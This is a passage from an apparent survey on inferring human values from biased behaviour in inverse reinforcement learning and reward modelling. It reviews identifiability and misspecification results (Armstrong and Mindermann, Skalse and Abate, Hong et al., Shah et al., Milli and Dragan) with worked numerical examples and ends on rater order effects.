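A better estimate of λ would settle the matter only if researchers knew whether λ measures a mistake or a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that researchers can't answer such questions from behavior alone. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner contains all the person's biases and turns the reward function into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior, and any reward function can produce it when paired with a suitable planner.

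Three extreme accounts fit the smoker's behavior perfectly. The smoker may be fully rational and value everything they do, including each cigarette. They may want nothing and smoke by rote. Or they may hate everything they do and pick the worst action every time. More observation doesn't help, because all three accounts predict the same behavior in every situation. A system that knew nothing about the planner couldn't rule out a reward function under which its own actions were at least half as bad as the worst possible.

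Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when several fit the data, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Once a program reproduces the smoker's behavior, a few more lines can add that the smoker values whatever they do. A realistic account needs far more detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects the price people offer for chocolate more than the price they offer for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favors the absurd accounts. It also can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

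The result about opposite values has been proved for programming languages that can express the reversal briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that every realistic account is complex, and they support this with informal arguments. One is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

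Loss aversion has two competing explanations, and neither is absurd. A person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains may be making a mistake, or losses may really matter that much to them. Both explanations predict the same choice on every 50-50 bet. But a system deciding for this person whether to take a 50-50 bet to win $150 or lose $100 should accept if the doubling is a mistake and refuse if it is a preference.

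Loss aversion may also be partly a preference and partly a mistake. If λ is 1.955 and the two contribute equally, each multiplies losses by about 1.4. The harm in the first calculation would then be worth about 70, compared with 51 if loss aversion were entirely a mistake and 100 if it were entirely a preference. Leaving λ out of the bias model therefore assumes that all of a person's loss aversion is a preference.

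Oprea's experiments with riskless "mirrors" bear on this question because someone who undervalues a certain payment has probably made a mistake. But even this conclusion depends on assuming that people prefer more money to less. An observer who assumed nothing about values could not rule out that participants wanted less.

Distorted probabilities cause a similar confusion. Tung and colleagues warn that a learner that assumes people weight outcomes by their actual probabilities will mix up what people value with how they weight uncertainty. Suppose a collision has a reward of −10 for a person, but they treat a 1% chance of one as if it were 4%, roughly as the 1992 formula for losses implies. The learner would infer a reward of −40. If a robot using this figure later faced a 50% chance of a collision, it would calculate an expected reward of −20, when the correct figure is −5.

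### Assumptions that can separate bias from value

People often agree about what someone wants, even when that person makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about values and rationality that they did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building a small number of them into reward inference. For the smoker, one might be that a sincere wish to quit, repeated over months, is better evidence of the smoker's values than the next cigarette. This seems right for most smokers, but it is a judgment about how to read the evidence, and no record of smoking could confirm it.

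Knowing how a person reaches a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing confidently. Alice may want to win the money or to flatter Bob by losing to him, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. She expects to win and calls for the money if she works out her chances from the cards, but if she judges from Bob's confidence, she expects to lose and calls to please him. Someone who could read her decision process as a computer program would know which she wanted, as long as the names in the program accurately described what they referred to. Reading a human brain this way is much harder because nobody has labeled its parts.

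Observers could also watch Alice play when she knows what Bob holds. If she then calls only with the better hand, most people would conclude that she wants the money. They would be assuming that she isn't trying to lose and failing at it, which is reasonable but again normative.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. Suppose two worlds would produce the same record of a person's behavior, but the person prefers a different action in each. A procedure that uses only the record gives the same answers in both worlds, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. A longer record of the same kind doesn't change this, but reliable statements of preference, experiments that change the person's situation, or good reasons to rule out one of the worlds can. Most of the Berkeley participants provided a reliable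 statement of preference when they asked for their advance plans to count for more.

A less demanding approach is to consider a few plausible bias models and infer from the data which fits best. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last one. They compared a model that allows only random error with one that also allows hyperbolic discounting. After six days of delay, the first model gave a very high probability that the paper mattered less to the person than the effort of writing it. When the person did the work, this model treated the whole record as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it started. The second model never gave a high probability that the person didn't care.

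This works because the researchers have already excluded the absurd planners, leaving only two candidates that behavior can help distinguish. But the comparison can still go wrong if it relies on predictive accuracy. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but a small error in how it represents the plan can bring its accuracy below 99%, and the comparison then favors the model with the wrong values.

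### What a discounter's behavior leaves open

Even a researcher who knows the bias exactly may not be able to recover the reward function, because several reward functions can fit the same behavior equally well, however much data there is. This problem is called partial identifiability. Skalse and Abate studied it for people who don't discount future rewards at a constant rate, and used a gym as an example.

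Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterward has a reward of 30. Going home at any point brings 0. Each reward arrives one step after the last, and the person discounts with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbolic curve with k = 1. At the start, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so it is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth

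−16 + 30/2 = −1,

so going home is now better.

A naive person buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. With steady discounting, all three types act alike. With hyperbolic discounting, a method has to assume one of them, and evidence for the curve d(t) doesn't show which assumption is right.

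Even if the method correctly assumes a naive person with this discount curve, a different set of rewards produces the same behavior. Suppose a person gets 1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits, so they like owning a membership but have no reason to use it. At the start, buying the membership and going home is worth 1, and after the purchase, exercising is worth −1. These are the same values as before, so a Boltzmann-rational version of this person would buy memberships and skip exercise exactly as often as the person who values the benefits.

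The two people need different advice. Without discounting, the full plan is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13 to the person who values the benefits, so a helpful system should encourage them to exercise. The person who likes owning a membership gets 1 from buying it and 0 from the full plan, so the system should leave them alone.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem can arise in nearly any environment in which actions affect what happens next and every sequence of actions eventually ends. Whatever a person's true reward function is, another one produces the same behavior but has a different best course of action under steady discounting. The exception is when the steady discount factor matches the person's discount over the first step, which is 0.5 in the gym example. A bias-aware method is meant to remove the bias, so the ambiguity affects the question the method is supposed to answer.

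The proof shows that a rival reward function exists, but not that it is plausible. Most people would reject the idea that someone pays for a gym membership because they like owning one, and so would a method with a sensible prior. Observing the person in other environments can also help. If the gym were closed, only someone who likes owning a membership would still buy one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work showing that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity for another common model of behavior, in which people discount the future at a constant rate. But this remedy requires a known bias model, so it can't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, which persists even if the observer knows how the person behaves in every environment.

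### How wrong the bias model can be

In practice, every bias model is at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors matter when a person chooses by one rule and the method assumes another. With unlimited data, the method finds a reward function that would produce the person's behavior under the assumed rule. The method is robust to the error if this reward function is always equivalent to the true one.

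Skalse and Abate consider two standards for treating the inferred and true reward functions as equivalent. The looser standard requires both functions to have the same best courses of action, while the stricter one requires them to rank all possible courses of action in the same order. Skalse and Abate also require that the method would succeed if its rule were correct, and that the rule could reproduce anything the person might do.

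| Assumed rule | Error in the rule | Same best action guaranteed? | Same order guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong β | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong form of random error, but the best action is still the most likely | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann-rational | A bias makes a worse action the most likely | No | No |
| Always optimal | Any error | No | No |
| Either rule | Wrong discount factor | No | No |
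| Either rule | Wrong probabilities for what actions lead to | No | No |

A wrong β is harmless because it multiplies all rewards by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. A method that assumes people always act optimally cannot treat any choice as a mistake, so if the smoker abstains on 5 days out of 100, it has to treat smoking and abstaining as equally good.

The condition that the best action must remain the most likely can be used to test whether it is safe to ignore a bias. If loss aversion is a mistake, accepting the even bet to win $150 or lose $100 is the better choice. A person with a λ between 1 and 1.5 usually accepts it, so an ordinary Boltzmann-rational method correctly infers that accepting is better, though it underestimates by how much. A person with a λ above 1.5 usually refuses, so the method wrongly infers that refusing is better. The averages of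 1.31 and 1.955 fall on either side of this threshold, so whether a developer can safely leave out loss aversion in this case depends on which meta-analysis is closer to the truth.

The results for discounting are more troubling. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward function, as they had presumed in their 2023 paper. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both put all courses of action in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, inverse reinforcement learning can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one.

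For example, suppose a person can take a direct route with a reward of 0, or a detour with a reward of 1 on its first step and 0 on its second. The person's discount factor is 0.95 per step, but the method assumes 0.94. Under that assumption, rewards of 189 and −200 for the detour's two steps would also explain why the person takes it, because 189 − 0.94 × 200 = 1. But with the correct factor, these rewards make the detour worth 189 − 0.95 × 200 = −1. The method could therefore fit the behavior perfectly and still infer rewards under which the person should avoid the route they prefer.

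This reversal requires rewards about 200 times as large as the detour's advantage. If the discount factor were off by only 0.001, the rewards would have to be about 2,000 times as large. A developer could rule out such values, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results. Limiting every reward to between −10 and 10 would prevent the reversal in this example. That limit wouldn't help if the detour's advantage were only 0.05, since an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can change the value of a reward of 10 by 0.1. Any restriction must also be loose enough to include the person's true reward function.

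Errors about the consequences of actions are just as harmful in principle. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid, on which a step to the right also slides up or down two times out of three. Two reward functions can give the same average reward for every step on this grid, even though on a dry grid one rewards steps to the right and the other steps to the left. A method that learns from someone on the slippery grid but assumes the grid is dry can't tell these reward functions apart.

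The same problem arises if a person is wrong about the probabilities, for example because of an illusion of control. A method that uses the true probabilities to explain their behavior is then using the wrong ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis of partial identifiability to an agent's whole model of the world, including its beliefs about cause and effect. It is about which actions remain possible after the environment changes, given everything that past behavior leaves uncertain.

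Small errors in the observed behavior can also reverse the inferred preference, for example when a person chooses option A 50.1% of the time but the estimate is 49.9%. Skalse and Abate prove that if behavior changes smoothly with the rewards, requiring the rewards to be large doesn't solve this problem, because large rewards can almost cancel out and leave the person nearly indifferent.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often a method would fail or how large a typical error would be. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan derived a more favorable bound in 2022 under stronger assumptions. Still, the lack of a guarantee matters when researchers can't check the inferred values another way. Published estimates of human discounting also differ by much more than 0.01.

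*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes errors in estimating behavior from errors in the assumed decision rule. Collecting more data reduces the first kind but doesn't correct a wrong rule. When the rule is wrong, the calculation still has a definite answer, but that answer may not be the person's own reward function. Results can therefore be stable across repeated samples and still be wrong.

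Skalse and Abate have not settled how these results apply to the biases behavioral economists study most. They leave open whether small errors in a hyperbolic discount curve are as dangerous as errors in a constant discount factor, and they suggest prospect theory as a subject for later work. The calculation with 1 + 10k shows that a wrong k can badly distort a value in a simple comparison, but it is not a general theorem.

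### Attention and learning

The standard rule also assumes that people know how good each option is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning this. It assumes only that the person eventually does about as well, on average, as they would have if they had known the best way to act from the start. An observer can then infer which action the person prefers in each situation, but nothing general about how they value the other actions. For example, the observer could learn that someone prefers the café to the donut shop, but not whether they prefer it enough to justify a long walk.

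Assuming that the person also follows the Boltzmann rule makes it possible to bound the error in the inferred rewards, and the bound depends on how often the person encounters each situation. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to know the exact value of every action, and someone who is still learning those values does not.

Raters may also fail to notice differences that matter to them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting β vary from one comparison to the next:

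log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (value of A − value of B).

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. β measures how much attention the rater gives the comparison, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the answer shown first. The values are those the rater would assign after considering everything relevant.

Suppose there is no default tendency and raters choose A 52.5% of the time. The answers might differ in quality by 0.1, with β = 1, or by 2, with β = 0.05. A standard reward model treats both cases as a small difference, which is dangerous if one answer contains a serious but well-hidden error. Even if researchers know β, a tenfold drop in attention means they need about 100 times as many labels to find out which answer is better. If they don't know β, they can't determine the size of the difference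 from any number of labels, because the labels depend only on the product of β and the difference. If η is also unknown, they may not even be able to tell which answer is better.

Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank answers in the wrong order, even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. B and C have the same layout, so C's mistakes stand out beside B, and 73% of raters prefer B. A's different layout makes it hard to compare with either, so only 52% prefer it to B and 52% to C. If each pair gets 100 ratings, B wins 48 + 73 = 121 times and A wins 52 + 52 = 104 times. When every pair gets the same number of ratings, the standard reward model ranks answers by total wins, so it puts B first.

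This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that a Boltzmann-rational method still finds the best action whenever people choose it most often, because their result applies only when some reward function can reproduce the observed behavior exactly. In Xing's model, each answer has a single score that must fit every comparison it appears in. The log-odds here are 0.08 for A over B and 0.99 for B over C, so consistent scores would require 1.07 for A over C, but the observed figure is 0.08. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, and the reward model's scores are a compromise that happens to reverse A and B.

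Xing found inconsistencies of this kind in votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models, and they were larger than chance would explain. Uneven attention could cause them, but so could differences in prompts and tastes among the many users who voted. In a separate perception experiment, response times contained information about the size of a difference that individual choices did not. Data on how long raters take could therefore help researchers distinguish close comparisons from difficult ones.

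### Testing for a bias by intervening

If passive observation can't reveal a bias, researchers could change what happens to the person and watch the response. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze when this works. They model a person who repeatedly chooses among several options and sees a good or bad outcome each time. The person's chance of picking an option equals the probability that it is the best one, given the outcomes seen so far.

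A person with a fixed bias misperceives outcomes at a constant rate. Suppose they remember half of their bad restaurant visits as good ones. A restaurant that is good on 40% of visits then seems good on 70%, and one that is good on 20% seems good on 60%. This person chooses exactly as someone with an accurate memory would if the true rates were 70% and 60%. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can't do better than chance at telling these two people apart, no matter how long they watch.

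In this example, the undetected bias leaves the restaurants in the right order but halves the apparent difference between them. The halving would matter if the observer had to decide whether the better restaurant was worth a higher price. The bias would matter much more if the person misremembered so many visits that the order reversed.

Confirmation bias works differently because it depends on what the person already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the more confident someone is that a restaurant is good, the more likely they are to reinterpret a bad visit as a good one. Such a person can keep choosing a worse restaurant forever, so their later choices don't correct the impression their earlier ones gave.

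An observer can detect this bias by arranging a run of bad outcomes. An unbiased person gives up on the restaurant, while a person with strong confirmation bias keeps going back. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many bad outcomes the test needs to reach a given accuracy. The calculation assumes that the person is already confident in the restaurant and that the observer knows what an unbiased person would believe at that point. The test can fail if the bias is fixed. For example, if the person sometimes misses good outcomes but always recognizes bad ones, a run of bad outcomes affects them exactly as it would affect an unbiased person.

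Deliberately giving people bad outcomes harms them, though Biechy and colleagues also describe a version of their method that never overrides the person's choices. They tested their results on simulated users and a small language model, not on people. They also leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from ordinary behavior, without intervening.

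## Simulations and experiments on inference with a wrong bias model

Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate model of human behavior is enough to infer mostly accurate values. Researchers have mostly used simulations to find out what happens outside the worst case. They give a simulated person a reward function and a bias, let a program infer the reward function from the person's behavior, and compare the inferred function with the original.

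A program can fail to correct for a bias that people have (a missed bias) or correct for one that they lack (a false bias). When an effect fails to replicate, the danger is a false bias. For example, a program might correct for loss aversion in people who weigh gains and losses equally. Most experiments test missed biases instead.

### Missed biases in random worlds

Chan and colleagues tested their bias formulas in 20 random Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are simplified worlds made up of states, actions, rewards, and the chances that an action leads from one state to another. Each MDP had ten states, two actions, and randomly chosen transitions between states. Three states carried rewards, with four possible values each, giving 64 candidate reward functions. They simulated people for 3, 15 or 30 steps, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each candidate.

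They scored the results by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gives the true reward function. If all 64 candidates start equally likely, the log loss before any data is ln 64, or about 4.2. It falls to 0.7 if the program raises the true candidate's probability to 50%, and rises to 6.9 if the program lowers it to 0.1%. A program that becomes confident in the wrong candidate can therefore do worse than one that ignores the data.

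This sometimes happened when Chan and colleagues used the Boltzmann rule to interpret biased people. In one small-grid example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead notices only the nearer of two rewards and walks toward it. If a program assumes the person considered both rewards, it infers that the farther one can't be much better. Whether the program had the right bias model mattered far more than which bias the person had.

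In many cases, a program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than the Boltzmann rule. So did a program that assumed the wrong one of two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor or a short planning horizon. This is reassuring about effects that shrink in replications, such as present bias for money. But the people in these tests all had a bias, so the results provide little evidence about effects that disappear.

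Chan and colleagues also found that biased behavior can reveal more about a person's values than rational behavior, if the program knows the bias exactly. In a driving task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four candidate reward functions. The log loss was 1.38, almost the same as for a blind guess among the four (ln 4 = 1.39). A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, and the log loss fell to 0.69.

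In the random worlds, every bias except the prospect theory one improved inference at some strength. The prospect theory formula only rescales the rewards, and the person then plans perfectly for the rescaled values, which may be why it didn't help. Optimism helped most, followed by the formula for the illusion of control with n = 0.1. But n below 1 describes the opposite of that illusion. With n = 0.1, the person thinks an action that works 80% of the time works only about 53% of the time.

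### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether the inferred reward gets steadily more accurate as the model of behavior improves. They first prove that the inferred reward can be wrong by a large part of its possible range, however close the assumed model is to a person's real behavior.

Suppose a person can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and an observer who sees them choose 1 infers that they like high settings. The person might really prefer low settings but be oddly drawn to a tiny stretch of the dial around 1. If the stretch is small enough, this quirk hardly changes the person's overall choices, but it explains the only choice the observer saw. Hong and colleagues construct such a quirk around exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely to happen in practice. The theorem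 also requires continuous actions, like the settings of a dial.

Their second theorem is more encouraging:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence,

where the KL divergence is between the person's actual choice probabilities and the model's predictions. The left side is an average over the records of behavior that the person might produce. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so a typical error is about 0.2 or less. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

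This theorem assumes that behavior is strongly log-concave in the reward, for both the person and the model. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a reward increases, it can't become more likely again if the reward increases further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate gets even better. The constant c reflects how strongly behavior responds to the reward, so the bound is loose if people act much the same regardless of what they want.

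The assumption can fail even in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares where going up is the best move if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The bound is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results partly because Hong and colleagues avoid the problem of ambiguity by assuming that only one reward function best fits the person's behavior. They also consider average records instead of the worst case. Their experiments infer only one number between 1 and 4, so they can't produce the error in the detour example, where a slightly wrong discount factor reversed the inferred preference only with rewards as extreme as 189 and −200.

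Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases. For myopia, the limit is

2 × A × R × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where A is the number of actions, R is the largest reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and factors of 0.98 and 0.9, this comes to 1,200. If the reward must lie between 1 and 4, the squared error can't exceed 9 anyway, so the bound is uninformative here unless c is very large. The formula does guarantee that the divergence disappears as the two discount factors converge.

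Their experiments are better evidence about moderate errors. In three grids, a simulated person could cross dangerous ground to reach a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The program inferred the value of the goal by assuming that the person had no bias. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping and went for the goal too often, while myopic ones settled for the waypoint. In both cases, small differences between the person and the program's model of them led to small errors in the inferred reward.

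The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and others were still learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten real people and trained a model to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off center. The researchers mixed this imitation model with a near-optimal model of the pilot in different proportions. They inferred the pad's location more accurately as the imitation model's share increased.

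This is decent evidence that small errors are usually harmless in such tasks, because the researchers knew where the pad was. But they improved the model by mixing in the right answer, and a new psychological theory might not approach real behavior so smoothly. Like the simulations, the test with human data is about a missed bias, so it doesn't show what happens if the model corrects for a mistake that pilots don't make.

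### Learning the bias from data

A program could avoid both mistakes if it learned people's biases instead of assuming them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then worked backward through the network to infer the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that they knew the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person planned close to optimally.

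The simulations covered 12 kinds of people moving around grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Six kinds made no random errors, and the other six planned in the same ways but made random errors. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward a system would earn by acting on the inferred values. All columns except the last use the neural network.

| Simulated person | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann-rational | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumed optimal |
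|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter with random error | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning how people plan worked better than assuming they were optimal or Boltzmann-rational. But the network could only approximate good planning. When the person was optimal, an exact planner earned 98.1%, about ten points more than the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

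Their conclusion holds for people who make no random errors. In these grids, the exact planner still earned 96.1% for the naive hyperbolic discounter although it ignored the discounting, so missing the bias lowered the result by only two points. When random errors were added, the exact planner treated them as deliberate and fell to 47.7%. Learning then worked far better if the researchers knew some of the rewards.

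The assumption that people are nearly optimal was essential when the researchers knew none of the rewards. Without it, the inferred values earned between −4% and 3% of the maximum on average. Yet one of these failed versions best predicted the optimal person's moves in new grids. It got 72% right, compared with 26% for the exact planner, whose inferred values were almost perfect. Exact prediction is difficult because several moves are often equally good, but accurate predictions clearly don't guarantee accurate values.

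This matters for models that researchers fit to large collections of human choices. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) describes one such model by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz. They trained a simple statistical model on the language model Llama's internal representations of gambles, using people's decisions from the choices13k dataset, which brought the model's choices closer to human ones. A model like this can learn whatever pattern the data contain, so it doesn't depend on whether a particular named effect replicates. But the training teaches it to predict choices, not to separate mistakes from values. Banerjee and colleagues also note that imitating people works well when data are abundant and new situations resemble the old ones.

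A program can learn only the rationality parameter β instead of a whole planner. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues gave simulated people four known reward functions, estimated β from their behavior, and used the estimate to infer unknown rewards. For people with myopia or duration neglect, this worked better than setting β to 1, but for optimists it did not. Even where estimating β helped, a program with the correct bias model often did much better.

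A study with seven people gave similar results. Estimating β helped when participants had to steer through a grid with slippery controls. It made little difference when they compared two routes, because they almost always chose the better one.

### Leaving out a real bias

A developer might sometimes do better to leave out a real bias. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated health app that decides when to encourage someone to pursue a distant goal, such as completing physical therapy. Encouragement makes the person less short-sighted for one step. All the simulated people were hyperbolic discounters, but some versions of the app assumed steady discounting.

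Moore and colleagues recommend a steady discount factor of 1/(1 + k), which is 0.5 when k is 1. A reward three steps away then gets a weight of 0.125, compared with 0.25 under the hyperbolic curve. The app therefore underestimates people's patience and encourages them more often than necessary. Moore and colleagues prove that in a simplified world, this app never withholds encouragement a person needs, as long as it also assumes encouragement is fully effective.

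They then tested the app in 1,000 random worlds in which it had to learn where people's actions led. The version with steady discounting did better than the one with the hyperbolic curve, even though the hyperbolic version was given each person's k. When the app was given where actions led from the start, the hyperbolic version did about as well as possible. The hyperbolic version's calculations were more sensitive to errors in what the app had learned, and these errors made it miss people who needed help.

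The comparison favors steady discounting in two ways. The app lost only 0.1 points for unnecessary encouragement but a full point when a person gave in to a distraction, so it could help too much with little penalty. The versions with a fixed steady discount factor also assumed that encouragement was fully effective, while the hyperbolic version used the true effect of encouragement, so some of the advantage may come from this assumption rather than the discount curve.

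The app also doesn't infer what people value, because the researchers choose the goal it promotes. The simulation leaves out preference reversals. Moore and colleagues suggest testing whether discounting at a steady rate would also be good enough for inferring rewards.

### Correcting for a bias that people lack

Chan and colleagues' random worlds could be used to test a false bias by pairing a rational person with a biased model, but their tests of wrong models all start with a biased person. Tung and colleagues' main result also concerns a missed bias. When simulated users are risk-sensitive, a prospect theory program infers better rewards than a standard learner does.

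Shah and colleagues' results show the effects of overlooking random error and of assuming it where there is none. When the network wrongly modeled a Boltzmann-rational person as optimal, the inferred values earned 8.5% of the maximum, compared with 90.7% under the correct model. When it wrongly modeled an optimal person as Boltzmann-rational, they earned 73.9%, compared with 87.3%. The first mistake lowered the result by 82 percentage points and the second by 13.

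Ghosal and colleagues also found that assuming too much random error is safer than assuming too little. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options, and it is worse by 1. A program with β = 1 gives this mistake a probability of 27%, but one with β = 5 gives it only 0.7%. The program with β = 5 will therefore strongly favor reward functions under which the choice was correct. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function fits their choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the program assumes.

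The case for including random error doesn't extend to loss aversion or present bias. Assuming too much random error makes a program less certain, but it doesn't favor one option over another. A correction for loss aversion shrinks the estimate of every harm by the same factor, however many choices the program observes, so if people aren't loss averse, the program ends up confident in the wrong values.

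Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, tested both mistakes with real people, but they studied teaching rather than an economic bias. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may act differently in order to teach it. Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. A person who doesn't mind the grass takes it as often as the pavement when they aren't teaching, but always takes it when they are, to show that it is allowed.

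If the robot starts out undecided and sees the person take the pavement, the right conclusion depends on whether the person is teaching. If the robot assumes no teaching, it lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. If it assumes teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. A robot that wrongly assumes teaching will therefore be certain that grass is forbidden in half the cases where grass is allowed.

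Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that wrongly assumes people are teaching it never does better than one that wrongly assumes they aren't. This is because a robot that doesn't expect teaching does at least as well with people who teach as with people who don't, and when people aren't teaching, it does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching.

The proof doesn't carry over to loss aversion or hyperbolic discounting, because it depends on people teaching in a way that helps the robot, or at least does no harm. People aren't loss averse in order to help the robot. Overlooking one of these biases could therefore do more harm than wrongly assuming it.

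Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had walked through grids with tiles in three colors. Some colors were safe and others cost points. One group earned points only for their own route, while the teaching group also earned the points of another person who would learn from their route. The robot had to infer which colors were safe. It made significantly more errors when it wrongly assumed that people were teaching than when it wrongly assumed that they were not.

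Even with participants who had a reason to teach, the robot that expected teaching did slightly but not significantly worse than the one that didn't. One reason is that the teaching model fit only 70% of these participants better than the ordinary model did. In a simulation where the other 30% didn't teach, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by ten points to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy barely changed. This explains only part of the result. The same problem could arise with loss aversion, which many people don't show.

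When Milli and Dragan allowed for a mixture of teaching and ordinary behavior, their more realistic model predicted people's moves much better, but the robot inferred the rewards no more accurately. They prove that a better predictive model can even make inference worse, because it may improve at predicting actions whose meaning is already obvious while getting worse at interpreting ambiguous ones.

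Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied both mistakes in cases where people may overlook options. A shopper might buy expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices. The opposite mistake is to assume that the shopper overlooked a pack that they had considered and rejected.

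Freedman and colleagues prove that these mistakes cancel out on average if they are equally likely and the person would make the same choice either way. For any pair of option sets, if one mistake does harm, the opposite mistake does an equal amount of good. A mistake can help because even a correct model sometimes draws the wrong conclusion from limited data, and a wrong model may happen to offset that error.

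The robot did worst when it wrongly assumed the person had considered the best option and was also unaware of some options the person did consider. The loss could then be about ten times the largest loss from either mistake alone. In a separate test, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so they crossed lava to get there, although the best choice was to avoid the lava and never reach the goal. The robot assumed the person had rejected this choice and inferred badly wrong values.

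None of these studies tested a false economic bias on real people, but an experiment like Milli and Dragan's could. Researchers could pay participants according to a known reward function, use separate questions to find those who aren't loss averse, and then infer the reward function from their choices with the loss-aversion coefficient λ set to 2.25. Repeating the inference with λ = 1 would show how much the false bias harms the result.

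## Biases in people who rate AI outputs, and attempts to correct their labels

Most of the evidence on loss aversion, discounting and anchoring comes from people who accepted bets, chose between payments or estimated quantities, not from people who rate AI answers. Researchers have found that the order of the answers, a confident tone, the wording of the question and suggestions from an AI can change raters' choices. Some of these effects resemble anchoring, but none is loss aversion or discounting.

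### The order of the answers

If a rater prefers one of two answers, swapping their positions shouldn't change the rater's choice. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual study, repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the answers swapped. Human raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average, so the order of the answers could have decided at most about one verdict in ten.

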